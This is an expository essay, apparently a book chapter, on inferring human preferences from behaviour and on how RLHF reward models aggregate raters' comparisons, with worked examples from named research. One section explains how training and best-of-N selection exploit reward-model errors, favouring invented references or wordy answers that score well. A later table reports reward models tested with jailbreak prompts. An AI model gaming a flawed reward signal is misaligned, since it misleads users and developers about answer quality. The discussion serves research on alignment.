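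The present bias that kept Nora out of her pension plan can explain this. Suppose the doughnut brings him 10 units of pleasure at once and 6 of regret later, a total of 4, while the salad brings 2 at once and 4 later, a total of 6. He halves the value of anything that comes later. When he sets out, both meals are in the future, so they are worth 2 and 3 to him and he heads for the café. At the door of the doughnut shop, the doughnut is worth 10 − 3 = 7, while the salad, which is still in the future, is worth 3. If he gives in on four evenings out of five, a program that assumes noisy rationality will infer that he prefers doughnuts, and each week's data will strengthen that inference.

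A diner may also be misinformed. Someone who loves noodles may walk past a noodle bar because they don't know it is open. Evans and his colleagues wrote a program that infers which combination of preferences, temptation and false beliefs best explains a diner's whole route. Human volunteers who were shown similar routes also explained them by temptation and ignorance. But the program could find these explanations only because Evans and his colleagues had specified which kinds of mistake to look for.

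### Any wants fit any behaviour

A more ambitious program would infer people's wants and mistakes together from behaviour alone. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved this impossible. They divide a person into a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour and contains all of the person's rationality and biases. Their one-line proof is that, for any behaviour and any reward function, one can define a planner that produces that behaviour from that reward function.

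More observation can't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows what the person would do in every possible situation. The problem is therefore worse than the one on the ramp, where runs on two slopes were enough to reveal friction and correct for it. An observer there who could choose any coefficient of friction for each run, even a negative one, could have made his runs agree with any value of g.

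Three explanations fit all behaviour and are plainly absurd. Take a diner who has a doughnut on weekdays and a salad at weekends.

| Planner | Reward function | What a helper would conclude |
|---|---|---|
| He does what he does, whatever he wants | Everything scores 0 | Nothing matters to him |
| He always takes the action with the highest immediate score | 1 for whatever he in fact does, 0 for anything else | He never makes a mistake |
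| He always takes the action with the lowest immediate score | −1 for whatever he in fact does, 0 for anything else | He should do anything but what he does |

When several explanations fit equally well, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. Any explanation that fits the diner's behaviour also generates that behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than a bare description of what he does. The three absurd explanations add only a few lines to that description, so they are about as short as an explanation can be. A sensible explanation would be longer because it would also have to state how strongly temptation affects him, how much an irrelevant number would change the price he offered for a keyboard, and so on for every other bias.

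They argue for this last step but do not prove it, since nobody has an exact definition of a sensible account. The argument also assumes a reasonable programming language, because in a contrived one any explanation could be the shortest. But a further result holds without comparing the lengths of sensible and absurd accounts. If we reverse the sign of every reward and make the planner aim for the lowest score instead of the highest, the behaviour stays the same and the program is barely longer. So even if the simplest account of the diner were the right one, an account in which he wants the exact opposite would be almost as simple.

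The problem remains even if we add running time to the measure of simplicity, or require the planner and the reward function to be about equally complicated. The second change would exclude the three explanations in the table, but not a combination that uses the first explanation on some days and the second on others.

### Assumptions that behaviour cannot supply

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the program needs "normative assumptions" about which wants are likely or what counts as reasonable behaviour, and that observation alone can't establish these. One might be that people don't systematically aim to fail. Another might be that a purchase influenced by a manipulative advertisement is weak evidence that the buyer wanted the product. Armstrong and Mindermann compare the problem to David Hume's argument that no set of facts implies what ought to be the case without a further premise.

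They also consider looking inside the person for evidence of what she wants. Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house, which loses only if Bob has the other two tens. Bob has been betting very confidently, and she calls his bet. She may want the money and have judged from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have judged from his confidence that he will. If Alice were a computer program, someone reading her code could see whether it estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner. But the reader would still have to assume that a variable labelled "chance of winning" represents that chance, and human brains have no such labels.

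People judge one another's wants all the time and often agree, so they must share some normative assumptions, though not all. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour, and Slovic and Tversky's experiment, in which people disagreed about the rational answer to Allais's questions. A program that learned to interpret the diner as his neighbours do would therefore also be learning the neighbours' own assumptions.

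### Rationality as a condition of interpretation

Donald Davidson thought we could infer people's wants only by assuming that they are roughly rational. He argued for this in "Mental Events" (1970) and later essays, on the grounds that we can attribute a belief or a want to someone only as part of a larger pattern of attitudes that makes sense of what she does. Suppose a man tells us he wants a salad, but pushes away every salad we bring him and can give no reason. At first we may think he is being perverse. If he never stops, we will decide that we misunderstood what he said.

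Davidson compared this with measuring length. We can assign lengths to things only if "longer than" is transitive. If a carpenter found that one rod was longer than a second, the second longer than a third, and the third longer than the first, he would conclude that the rods had changed or that his method was faulty, not that "longer than" isn't transitive.

A physicist who assumes a frictionless plane can later add friction and still have a theory of how blocks move. If Davidson is right, we cannot drop the assumption of rationality in the same way, because without assuming that people's actions generally make sense in light of their wants, we would have no theory of wants left to improve. We can still relax the assumption in places. Davidson accepted that people give in to temptation and deceive themselves, but he thought we could recognise these lapses only against a background of attitudes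 that mostly fit together. Similarly, the program that Evans and his colleagues wrote models the diner as planning his route sensibly except that he puts too little weight on what comes later.

Davidson's argument excludes two of the three absurd explanations. If a man would do the same whatever he wanted, or always does what he wants least, we can't make sense of his actions by citing his wants. But the argument doesn't exclude the remaining explanation, in which the diner is perfectly rational because he wants exactly what he does, including every missed bus and spilt coffee. To exclude that, we need another of Davidson's principles, that an interpreter should as far as possible find people right about the world and attracted to things the interpreter considers worth wanting. This is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, and it relies on the interpreter's values, as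 Beck's tiebreaker for the undecided pension saver did.

The argument therefore supports assuming a good deal of rationality, but it doesn't support any particular formula or level of self-control for the diner. Davidson also accepted that several interpretations may fit a person equally well, much as we can give the temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit. This comparison suits the choice between β = 1 and β = 2, which changes only the scale. It works less well for whether the diner wants the doughnut or the salad, because a helper would bring him a different meal depending on the interpretation.

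### Slightly wrong models tested on simulated people

No behavioural model will be exactly right, so a program's designers need to know whether a nearly right model leads to nearly right conclusions about what people want. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, investigated this with simulated people. They point out that nobody knows a real person's true reward function, and that an experimenter who guessed it wrongly couldn't find out. They therefore started with a perfect planner and gave it one flaw at a time, such as short-sightedness, optimism or an exaggerated belief in its control over events. They then used other programs to estimate its reward function from its behaviour.

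When a program treated the flawed planner as noisily rational, its conclusions could be worse than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its initial guess. In one case, a short-sighted planner took a nearby reward because another was too far away for it to see. The program assumed the planner had seen both, and inferred that the nearby reward could not be much smaller than the other. Programs given the type of flaw but not its exact strength often did much better. Even a program that assumed the wrong type of short-sightedness did better than one that assumed noisy rationality.

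Chan and colleagues also found that a flawed planner can reveal more about its wants than a perfect one, provided the program has a correct model of the flaw. They simulated a driver with four possible reward functions, which differed in the weight they gave to speed, among other things. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between two other cars under all four, so the program learned almost nothing. A driver who planned only three steps ahead merged in some cases, but tried to overtake by leaving the road if he cared enough about speed. Watching him halved the program's uncertainty, which is equivalent to narrowing the four possibilities to two.

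Random mistakes can help for a similar reason. If the man at lunch always took the better option, we would learn that he prefers the doughnut but not by how much. If he sometimes chooses the salad, we can infer the strength of his preference from how often he does so, as long as we know β. This is encouraging for research on human biases, but most of the tests used small artificial worlds, and the flaws helped only when they had certain strengths.

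### One theorem for pessimists and one for optimists

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove that a nearly correct model of behaviour does not guarantee a nearly correct estimate of a person's reward function without further assumptions. Their theorem applies when people choose from a continuous range of actions, such as how far to turn a wheel. For any behavioural model, any set of observed actions and any margin, however small, some possible person differs from the model by less than that margin. She is more likely to take the observed actions than any others, yet the squared error in the program's estimate of her reward function is more than half of the largest possible. The error can therefore be as large as we like if the range of possible reward functions is wide enough.

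In a version of an example from Hong and colleagues, a man sets the sweetness of his tea on a dial from 0 to 1. He likes it unsweetened and usually behaves as the model predicts, but he has an odd fixation on a tiny part of the dial at 1. Because that part is so small, his behaviour hardly differs from the model overall. But if the program's only observations are of him choosing 1, it will infer that he likes his tea very sweet. Hong and colleagues think such cases are unlikely in practice, because the fixation has to coincide exactly with the actions the program observes.

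Their second theorem gives a guarantee:

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × D

D measures how far the model's choice probabilities are from the person's real ones, averaged over the situations she meets. The number c comes from a condition called strong log-concavity, which requires the model's fit to the data to worsen at some minimum rate as we move away from the best-fitting reward function. A larger c means a faster minimum rate. If the model is nearly right, the true reward function must fit the data nearly as well as the best-fitting one. If the fit also worsens quickly with distance, the two functions can't be far apart.

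Suppose the man at lunch has a true gap of 1.10 between doughnut and salad. With β set to 1, the model predicts that he will take the doughnut 75 per cent of the time, but he is slightly more reliable and takes it 80 per cent of the time. The program infers a gap of 1.39, an error of 0.29. Here D is 0.007, and if we know that the gap lies between −2 and 2, c is about 0.105. The theorem limits the squared error to 0.13, so the error is at most 0.37. A better model that halved D would also halve the limit on the squared error.

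The condition implies, roughly, that an option that becomes less attractive as some reward rises can't become more attractive again as the reward rises further. Hong and colleagues describe a simple maze that violates it. Going up is worth θ or 10 − θ, whichever is larger, where θ is the unknown reward. It is the best move only if θ is below 4 or above 6. Somebody who goes up may therefore have either a very low θ or a very high one, so two reward functions that are far apart fit their behaviour equally well.

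They also tested the idea on ten people playing a computer game in which the player steers a falling spacecraft to a landing pad. The program had to infer the pad's position from their steering. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways, so a model of near-perfect play did not describe them accurately. As the researchers mixed more of the players' real behaviour into the model, the error in the inferred position shrank steadily. They could measure this error because the game fixed the pad's position, as Gode and Sunder had fixed their traders' values.

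### A discount rate that is slightly wrong

In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) reached a much gloomier conclusion and criticised Hong and colleagues on three points. They object first to comparing reward functions by squared distance. Gaps of 1.39 and 0.69 between doughnut and salad imply the same preference but have a squared distance of 0.48, while gaps of 0.01 and −0.01 imply opposite preferences but have a squared distance of only 0.0004. Their second objection is that the theorems assume exactly one reward function fits the data best, which is rarely true. Their third is that Hong and colleagues don't establish whether strong log-concavity holds in typical cases. The first two objections seem right. The third is a little harsh, since Hong and colleagues did publish a counterexample and test several biases, but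 nobody has shown that real people meet the condition.

Skalse and Abate instead compare how two reward functions rank all possible ways of behaving. The distance is 0 if the rankings are identical, 1 if they are opposite and about 0.5 if they are unrelated. They prove that the noisy rationality model is safe for a person if and only if she behaves as a noisily rational person would with a reward function close to hers by this measure. A man who slightly overrates doughnuts meets this condition, but the tempted diner doesn't, because he behaves like a noisily rational person who loves doughnuts.

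By this standard, the wrong β is harmless as long as it is positive, but a small error in measuring behaviour can reverse the inferred preference. If β is 1, a man chooses the doughnut 50.25 per cent of the time when the gap is 0.01, and 49.75 per cent of the time when it is −0.01. The reversal would matter little if he hardly cared which meal he got, but he may have strong preferences and be very bad at acting on them. The program can't distinguish these two cases, because only the product of β and the gap affects the choices.

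Their most surprising result is about the discount rate. Suppose a woman values tomorrow's rewards at 95 per cent of today's. She can go to a party, which is fun tonight but gives her a hangover tomorrow, or stay at home, which is worth 0. She goes half the time, so the two options must be equally good for her. If the hangover is worth −100 units, the fun must be worth 95. A program that is given the value of the hangover, but assumes that she values tomorrow at 90 per cent, infers that the fun is worth only 90. If the program is then given her true discount rate but keeps the inferred reward, it will calculate that going out is worth −5 units overall. The noisy rationality formula then predicts that she will go less than 1 per cent of the time.

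If the hangover took away only 10 units, the same mistake would have produced an error of half a unit. The error grows with the size of the rewards that offset each other across time, even if the assumed discount rate is only very slightly wrong. Skalse and Abate's proof relies on this. They take any reward function, add 0.9x to an early reward and subtract x from the reward one step later. The two changes cancel out for a program that discounts at 0.9, but they make the sequence worse by 0.05x for a person who discounts at 0.95, and x can be as large as we like. They conclude that no two different discount rates are close enough to guarantee a distance below 0.5, so the program may infer wants that are practically unrelated to the real ones. They prove the same for errors about how the world responds to the person's actions.

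These worst-case results show that some reward functions would mislead the program, but not that many people have them. Hong and colleagues derive a limit on the error from short-sightedness that shrinks as the assumed discount rate approaches the true one. The two results are compatible because Hong and colleagues assume their log-concavity condition and a single best-fitting answer, while Skalse and Abate allow any reward for any step. A programmer could exclude enormous rewards that nearly cancel out. Skalse and Abate agree that such restrictions might help, but the programmer would have to be sure they didn't exclude what the person really wants.

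### Demonstrators who are learning or slightly mistaken

Most of this work assumes that the demonstrator's way of behaving stays the same. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) considers people who are still finding out what they like, such as a film viewer who tries several genres before settling on thrillers. What a program can infer about her preferences depends on how she learns them.

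Suppose first that we know only that her average loss, compared with always choosing the best option, shrinks towards zero. The program can then do well at identifying her favourite by predicting that it is whatever she chose last. But Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that no method is guaranteed to recover the rest of her reward function. Once she watches only thrillers, her behaviour may be the same whether she finds westerns tolerable or hates them.

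The program can learn more if she is noisily rational and her own estimates of the rewards gradually become correct. She will then keep watching the occasional western, and how often she does so shows how much she likes them. If the program knows β and can fix the zero point of the scale, it can recover her whole reward function by counting her choices. Her early confusion matters less as her choices accumulate. If a diner takes the doughnut half the time for his first 20 lunches and 80 per cent of the time after that, he will have taken it at about 74 per cent of his first 100 lunches, and the inferred gap will be 1.05. After a thousand lunches the gap will be 1.35, close to the correct 1.39. As in the driving experiment, the program learns more from somebody who keeps making mistakes than from somebody who stops making them.

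Other researchers let the program choose the settings in which it observes an expert. Skalse and Abate show that the ambiguity left by the standard behavioural models is harmless if the program uses the inferred reward function only in the setting where it learned it, but may matter in a new one. Observing the same expert in two sufficiently different settings can remove this ambiguity, much as timing a block on two slopes separated gravity from friction. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) present a program that first observes an expert in each available setting, then requests more demonstrations where it estimates they will be most informative. It needed as few as a fifth of the demonstrations that other methods required to learn an equally useful reward function.

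Villin and colleagues prove a limit on how far the program can fall short of the best possible behaviour in the available settings, and doubling the number of rounds of demonstrations roughly halves this limit. Their guarantees also hold for experts who don't quite fit the model, for example because the program uses the wrong β, but with an added error proportional to how far the expert falls short of the best behaviour. This is much more encouraging than Skalse and Abate's result, but it rests on stronger assumptions. The program is given in advance the features of the world that the expert cares about, and has to learn only how much each one matters, within fixed limits. This restricts the huge offsetting rewards that made the discount rate so dangerous.

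A surgeon whose hand occasionally slips may be close enough to the best behaviour for this guarantee to be useful, but the diner who gives in on four evenings out of five is too far from it. He loses 2 units by his own standards each time he gives in, and watching him at other doughnut shops will still lead the program to infer that he wants doughnuts, unless its designers have accounted for temptation.

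## People who rate AI answers: one scoring function for many judges

The program that watched the diner had to infer only one person's wants. Companies that build chatbots ask many people which answers they prefer, and usually treat all the replies as evidence about a single reward function. They then train the chatbot to score well on that function, so a false assumption about the raters can affect everyone who uses the chatbot.

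### From comparisons to a score

After its first training, a language model can continue a text but may not answer a question helpfully. Developers usually train it next on good answers that people have written. They then use people's comparisons of answers, because most people find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to write an ideal one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from PRISM, a collection of ratings by 1,500 people in 75 countries. When someone asked who the president of South Africa was, one model replied "Jacob Zuma", while another named Cyril Ramaphosa and suggested checking the latest news. The rater preferred the second answer.

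Developers use many such choices to fit a reward model, a program that reads a question and an answer and returns a score. It is often a language model whose last layer they have replaced with one that produces a number. They adjust it until its scores make the raters' choices as probable as possible under a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A beats B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

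Here r(A) is the score of answer A. This is the noisy rationality formula for two options, with β set to 1. If 75 per cent of raters prefer A, its score should be 1.10 higher than B's. Only the gap matters, since adding the same number to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged.

In the last step, the language model learns by trial and error to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimisation, a popular shortcut, skips the separate reward model but relies on the same formula.

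The formula assumes that one number can express everything that makes an answer better or worse, including its accuracy, tact and length. It also assumes that all raters share the same underlying scores. Because it ranks answers by a single number, it makes preferences transitive. It assumes that the chance of a mistake depends only on the gap between the two scores, not on whether an answer is technical or misleading. A developer can check some of the consequences. For example, if raters prefer A to B 75 per cent of the time, and B to C 75 per cent of the time, the two gaps in score add up to 2.20, so raters should prefer A to C 90 per cent of the time.

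### Three groups and a circle

Suppose that three equally large groups of raters rank three answers like this:

| Group | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

These are the moody man's three orders, so again A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two to one, even though each rater here is consistent.

No three scores can reproduce these results. Under the formula, the odds of A against B, B against C and C against A always multiply to 1, because the gaps between the scores add up to zero. Here each is 2 to 1, so they multiply to 8. The best fit has to predict the right total number of wins for each answer. Each answer wins two thirds of its comparisons with one rival and one third with the other, or half overall, so the best fit gives all three the same score. It therefore predicts an even split for every pair, when the actual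 split is 2 to 1. Collecting more ratings would not change this.

A developer who saw only the scores might conclude that the raters had no preference. If the first group were slightly larger, with 34 per cent of the raters to the others' 33 per cent each, A would win just over half of its comparisons and get the highest score. A language model trained only to maximise the score would then always give A, though 66 per cent of raters prefer C to A. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) argues that an even mixture of the answers would represent such raters better than any way of breaking the tie.

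Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, prove that scores can match the majority's choice in every pair only if there is no circle of this kind. They also prove that a circle becomes almost certain as the number of answers grows, if at least three raters rank the answers at random, with some answers more popular than others. With only three raters and three answers, and every order equally likely, the chance of a circle is one in 18, but a language model can produce an enormous number of answers to a single question. The theorem shows only that there is almost certainly a circle somewhere, possibly among answers that nobody would want.

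An alternative, Nash learning, doesn't use scores. Developers train a program to predict how often raters would prefer one answer to another. The language model is then trained against a copy of itself to give the answer raters would prefer. With the three groups above, the best strategy for both is to give A, B and C a third of the time each, as in rock, paper, scissors. This mix reflects the raters' disagreement, but a user who asks the same question twice may get different answers.

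### What a pooled score measures

Differences among raters cause other problems besides circles. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, study "hidden context", which is anything that affects a choice but is missing from the data, such as the rater's identity. They prove that if raters compare all pairs of answers equally often, the reward model ranks the answers by Borda count, a voting rule that orders options by their average chance of beating the others.

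Their example is a chatbot that advises school students on applying to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students in the United States. Suppose that a paragraph about the grants wastes the time of 80 per cent of students, a loss of 1 unit each, and is worth 20 units to each of the rest. The average student gains 3.2 units. But the answer with the paragraph loses four comparisons out of five to the answer without it, so it scores 1.39 lower. The man who chose the doughnut four times out of five produced the same gap, so the formula cannot distinguish one person whose choices vary from a population whose members disagree but never waver.

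A better method could not recover the average benefit from these comparisons either. If the paragraph were worth only 2 units to the low-income students, the average student would lose 0.4 units, yet every comparison would come out the same. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover average utility from comparisons alone. They also show that the ordinary reward model ranks answers by average utility roughly when opinions vary at random and by the same amount for every answer. But opinions about the grant paragraph vary far more than opinions about spelling would. Ignoring how strongly people feel isn't always a fault, though, since a company that gave most weight to the strongest feelings might serve its most extreme users.

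The Borda count also depends on which other answers the raters saw. Suppose 60 per cent of them rank three answers A, B, C, and 40 per cent rank them B, C, A. Most prefer A to B, but B wins 70 per cent of its comparisons overall and A only 60 per cent, so B gets the higher score. A would have come top if the developers had left out C, which every rater ranks below B. The pooled score therefore violates context-independence even though every rater satisfies it. It also rewards lying, because A would win if the 60 per cent pretended to prefer C to B.

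### How much raters disagree

*ResponseRank* (2025) describes MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 comparisons between answers. Four people from a pool of 227 judged each pair, two with a graduate degree in the relevant subject and two ordinary online workers. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, found that the two experts gave different verdicts on 50.1 per cent of the pairs, though sometimes one expert chose a winner and the other called a tie. In 2,885 cases, the experts agreed with each other and the ordinary workers agreed with each other. The two groups named opposite winners in 9.2 per cent of these cases. Jha treats this figure as a minimum because these were the easier cases.

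The experts and the ordinary workers disagreed about equally often whether the answers came from language models of similar or very different quality. This is some evidence against the assumption that mistakes depend only on the gap in score, though a good model can write a bad answer. Agreement also varies between datasets. *TaP* (2025) reports that its human raters agreed nearly 80 per cent of the time, and gives a range of 60 to 75 per cent for comparison.

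Averages can hide these disagreements. Jha ranked the six language models in MultiPref twice, once using the experts' judgements and once using the ordinary workers', and got the same order. He estimates that with ten models spread over the same range, there would be an 86 per cent chance of the two rankings differing. He suspects, but did not test, that the disagreements affect reward models more than rankings, because reward models learn from individual comparisons.

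People are also inconsistent in their own judgements. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same answer 68 per cent of the time. The figure was 73.9 per cent if they had first called the answer much better, and 58.6 per cent if slightly better. The sample is tiny, but the pattern fits the Bradley-Terry formula, which predicts that people reverse weaker preferences more often. To separate these reversals from lasting differences between people, developers need several judgements of the same answers and a record of who made each one. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) provides 2,582 prompts with at least ten raters each, but Jha notes that another widely used dataset has no record of its raters' identities.

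Some ratings may not express a preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, point out that raters must rate even a routine greeting, about which they may have no view. On harder questions, such as whether an answer is politically neutral, they may form a view on the spot, like the students who priced the bets. Leaving out the least consistent raters changed the majority's verdict on whether something was harmful for 18.6 per cent of prompts and moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale, whereas purely random mistakes would mostly have cancelled out.

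### Why small errors grow

An error in a reward model can do more harm than an error in a shopkeeper's forecast of umbrella sales, because developers use the model's scores to select answers as well as to predict ratings.

In best-of-N sampling, the simplest way to use a reward model, the language model writes N answers and the program keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose one answer in a hundred contains an impressive but invented reference, and the reward model scores it above every honest answer. The reward model would misjudge only one answer in a hundred. But the program would pick an answer with an invented reference 63 per cent of the time when N is 100, and 99 per cent of the time when N is 500.

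Reinforcement learning has a similar effect. Developers usually train the language model to maximise

average score − τ × distance from the starting model

where the distance measures how far the probabilities of its answers have moved, and τ sets the penalty for moving them. The ideal result multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(r/τ) and rescales the results to add up to 1. If an answer's score is one unit too high, its odds against the other answers will be 2.7 times too high when τ is 1, and about 22,000 times too high when τ is 0.1.

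Training also changes which answers the reward model has to judge. Liu, Shi and Sun explain that the language model may start to produce kinds of text that were rare or absent in the raters' comparisons. A reward model that predicts those comparisons well may therefore still guide training badly. Typical results are repetitive, wordy or exaggerated answers that score well but that people dislike. Training a language model amounts to searching for the cases where the reward model's simplifications matter most, whereas a physicist who ignores friction doesn't go on to search for the slope where friction matters most.

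A larger τ reduces both the damage and the improvement. Developers can also average the scores of several reward models, or lower uncertain scores. Averaging helps when the reward models make different mistakes, but it can't remove a bias they all learned from the same raters.

### The objection to preferences as a target

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object to the target itself, however accurately a program could measure it. They criticise an approach they call "preferentist", which combines four ideas. The first is that people roughly maximise a utility function, and the second is that rational agents, including AI systems, maximise expected utility. The third is that an AI system that serves one person should satisfy that person's preferences, and the fourth is that a system that serves many people should satisfy their combined preferences.

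Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people form preferences from reasons and values, and that a score records the verdict without the reasons. One rater may prefer a blunt answer because it is true, and another a gentle answer because it is kind, and it may be that neither has a fixed rate for trading truth against kindness. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that developers confuse judgements against a standard with overall preferences. A rater who picks the less harmful answer is applying a standard, and may not want that answer, all things considered.

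They would still use learned rewards for narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade their values off against one another. Elsewhere, they would rely on agreed standards, such as those that could forbid converting Bob. The standards for a tutor, say, would differ from those for a search engine. They offer this as a research programme rather than a finished method. Developers who followed it would still need a way to check whether an answer met the standards, and might well ask raters to compare answers, but they would know which question the raters were answering.

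Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, tried to measure how common the preferentist approach is. They read 94 papers on making AI systems follow human values. By their count, 79 per cent of the papers neither defined nor described values, 82 per cent used preferences as a stand-in for values, 87 per cent used some form of utility maximisation, and 91 per cent did not specify whose values they meant.

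Some of these figures are unsurprising given the method. Smart and colleagues started from four influential papers on training models with human feedback and collected 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cited them. They favoured the most cited and kept those in which values were a central concern. A search that starts from papers on learning from preferences will mostly find papers on the same subject, and the researchers say that utility maximisation is built into the technique. Classifying the papers was also difficult. Pairs of readers agreed about 85 per cent of the time on whether a paper relied on preferences or principles, but only 75 per cent of the time on whether it defined values. The survey is good evidence that this well-known group of papers contains little about what values are, but weaker evidence about AI safety research as a whole.

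### A first step that developers can improve

Assuming that all raters share the same tastes does little harm where their tastes hardly differ. For example, almost everyone who asks for the president's name wants the correct name. Ghafouri and colleagues, despite their title, think the standard model is a reasonable approximation if raters understand the question in the same way, already have stable views, and can express them without distortion. They expect many comparisons between a clearly good answer and a clearly bad one to meet these conditions. The method has also worked in practice. Rodemann, Garcés Arias and colleagues (2025), in *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment*, acknowledge that models trained on human feedback have outperformed larger ones at following instructions and summarising texts.

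Developers can also relax the assumption. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained their reward model to learn a range of possible scores for each answer instead of a single score. They tested it on a dataset in which some raters had judged answers by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. They then measured how often each reward model preferred a harmful answer to a safe one when given jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer.

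| Reward model | Preferred the harmful answer | Agreed with raters about helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Trained on harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Trained on both, single score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Trained on both, bottom of the range | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The method in the last row ranks answers by a score near the bottom of their range. Helpful but harmful answers have a wide range because the two kinds of rater disagreed about them, so they fall in the ranking. This nearly halved the failures and lowered helpfulness by two percentage points, and nobody had to specify which raters had used which standard.

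Other researchers vary the rationality parameter β. Giving each rater their own β allows for differences in reliability, but the same rater may be reliable about cookery and unreliable about statistics. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, therefore set it separately for each comparison:

β = 1/(1 + e^(−k(θ − D)))

D is another language model's estimate of the probability that the rater's choice reflects a known bias. β falls as D rises, with k controlling how sharply it falls and θ controlling at what point. If k is 10 and θ is 0.5, a choice with a D of 0.1 gets a β of 0.98, and a choice with a D of 0.9 gets 0.02. The reward model learns very little from a choice with a β that low.

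They tried this on questions designed to bring out biases. In the best-known one, people read about Linda, a former student activist, and tend to judge it more likely that she is a feminist bank teller than that she is a bank teller, which is impossible. The researchers simulated raters who preferred the biased answer three times out of four. On the larger of two datasets, a language model trained with any fixed β gave the right answer about 1.8 per cent of the time. Changing the fixed β could not help, because every positive value ranks the answers in the same order, as it did for the doughnut and the salad. With a varying β, the model was right 67.6 per cent of the time, compared with 42.4 per cent before this training.

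The improvement is large, but no real raters took part, and every question had a known right answer. The method also worked only for biases the judging model could recognise. For four kinds of bias it detected barely better than chance, accuracy rose by no more than one percentage point. Horter and colleagues acknowledge the risk of paternalism in letting a language model overrule what people say they prefer. The risk is small for Linda, where logic determines the right answer, and for gas tariffs, where the size of the bill does. It would be much greater if the judging model treated Nora's choice of $100 today as a bias.

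Rodemann and colleagues propose fixing some principles in advance because, they argue, people are better at agreeing on rational principles than at following them. Their main example is transitivity. If someone tells a program that they prefer A to B and B to C, the program infers that they prefer A to C instead of asking, so the resulting ranking cannot contain a cycle.

This is sensible if any circular preferences would have come from tiredness or confusion. But if a program used the same method on the majority choices of the three groups, the order of the questions would determine the winner. Asking about A against B and then B against C puts A on top, while asking about B against C and then C against A puts B on top. The data would look consistent, and nobody would learn that the raters disagreed.

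Rodemann and colleagues also report a test of two methods for choosing each next word when a language model writes. The first method scored higher, by 87.2 to 82.8, on a measure of how closely the text resembles human writing. The second scored higher, by 89.7 to 82.2, on a measure fixed in advance, which rewards text for being coherent and not repeating itself. Human judges preferred the second method's text 66 per cent of the time for coherence and 59 per cent for fluency. This supports using well-chosen principles, but the first measure was based on what people write, not on which texts they prefer. The evidence against it came from asking people to compare two texts.
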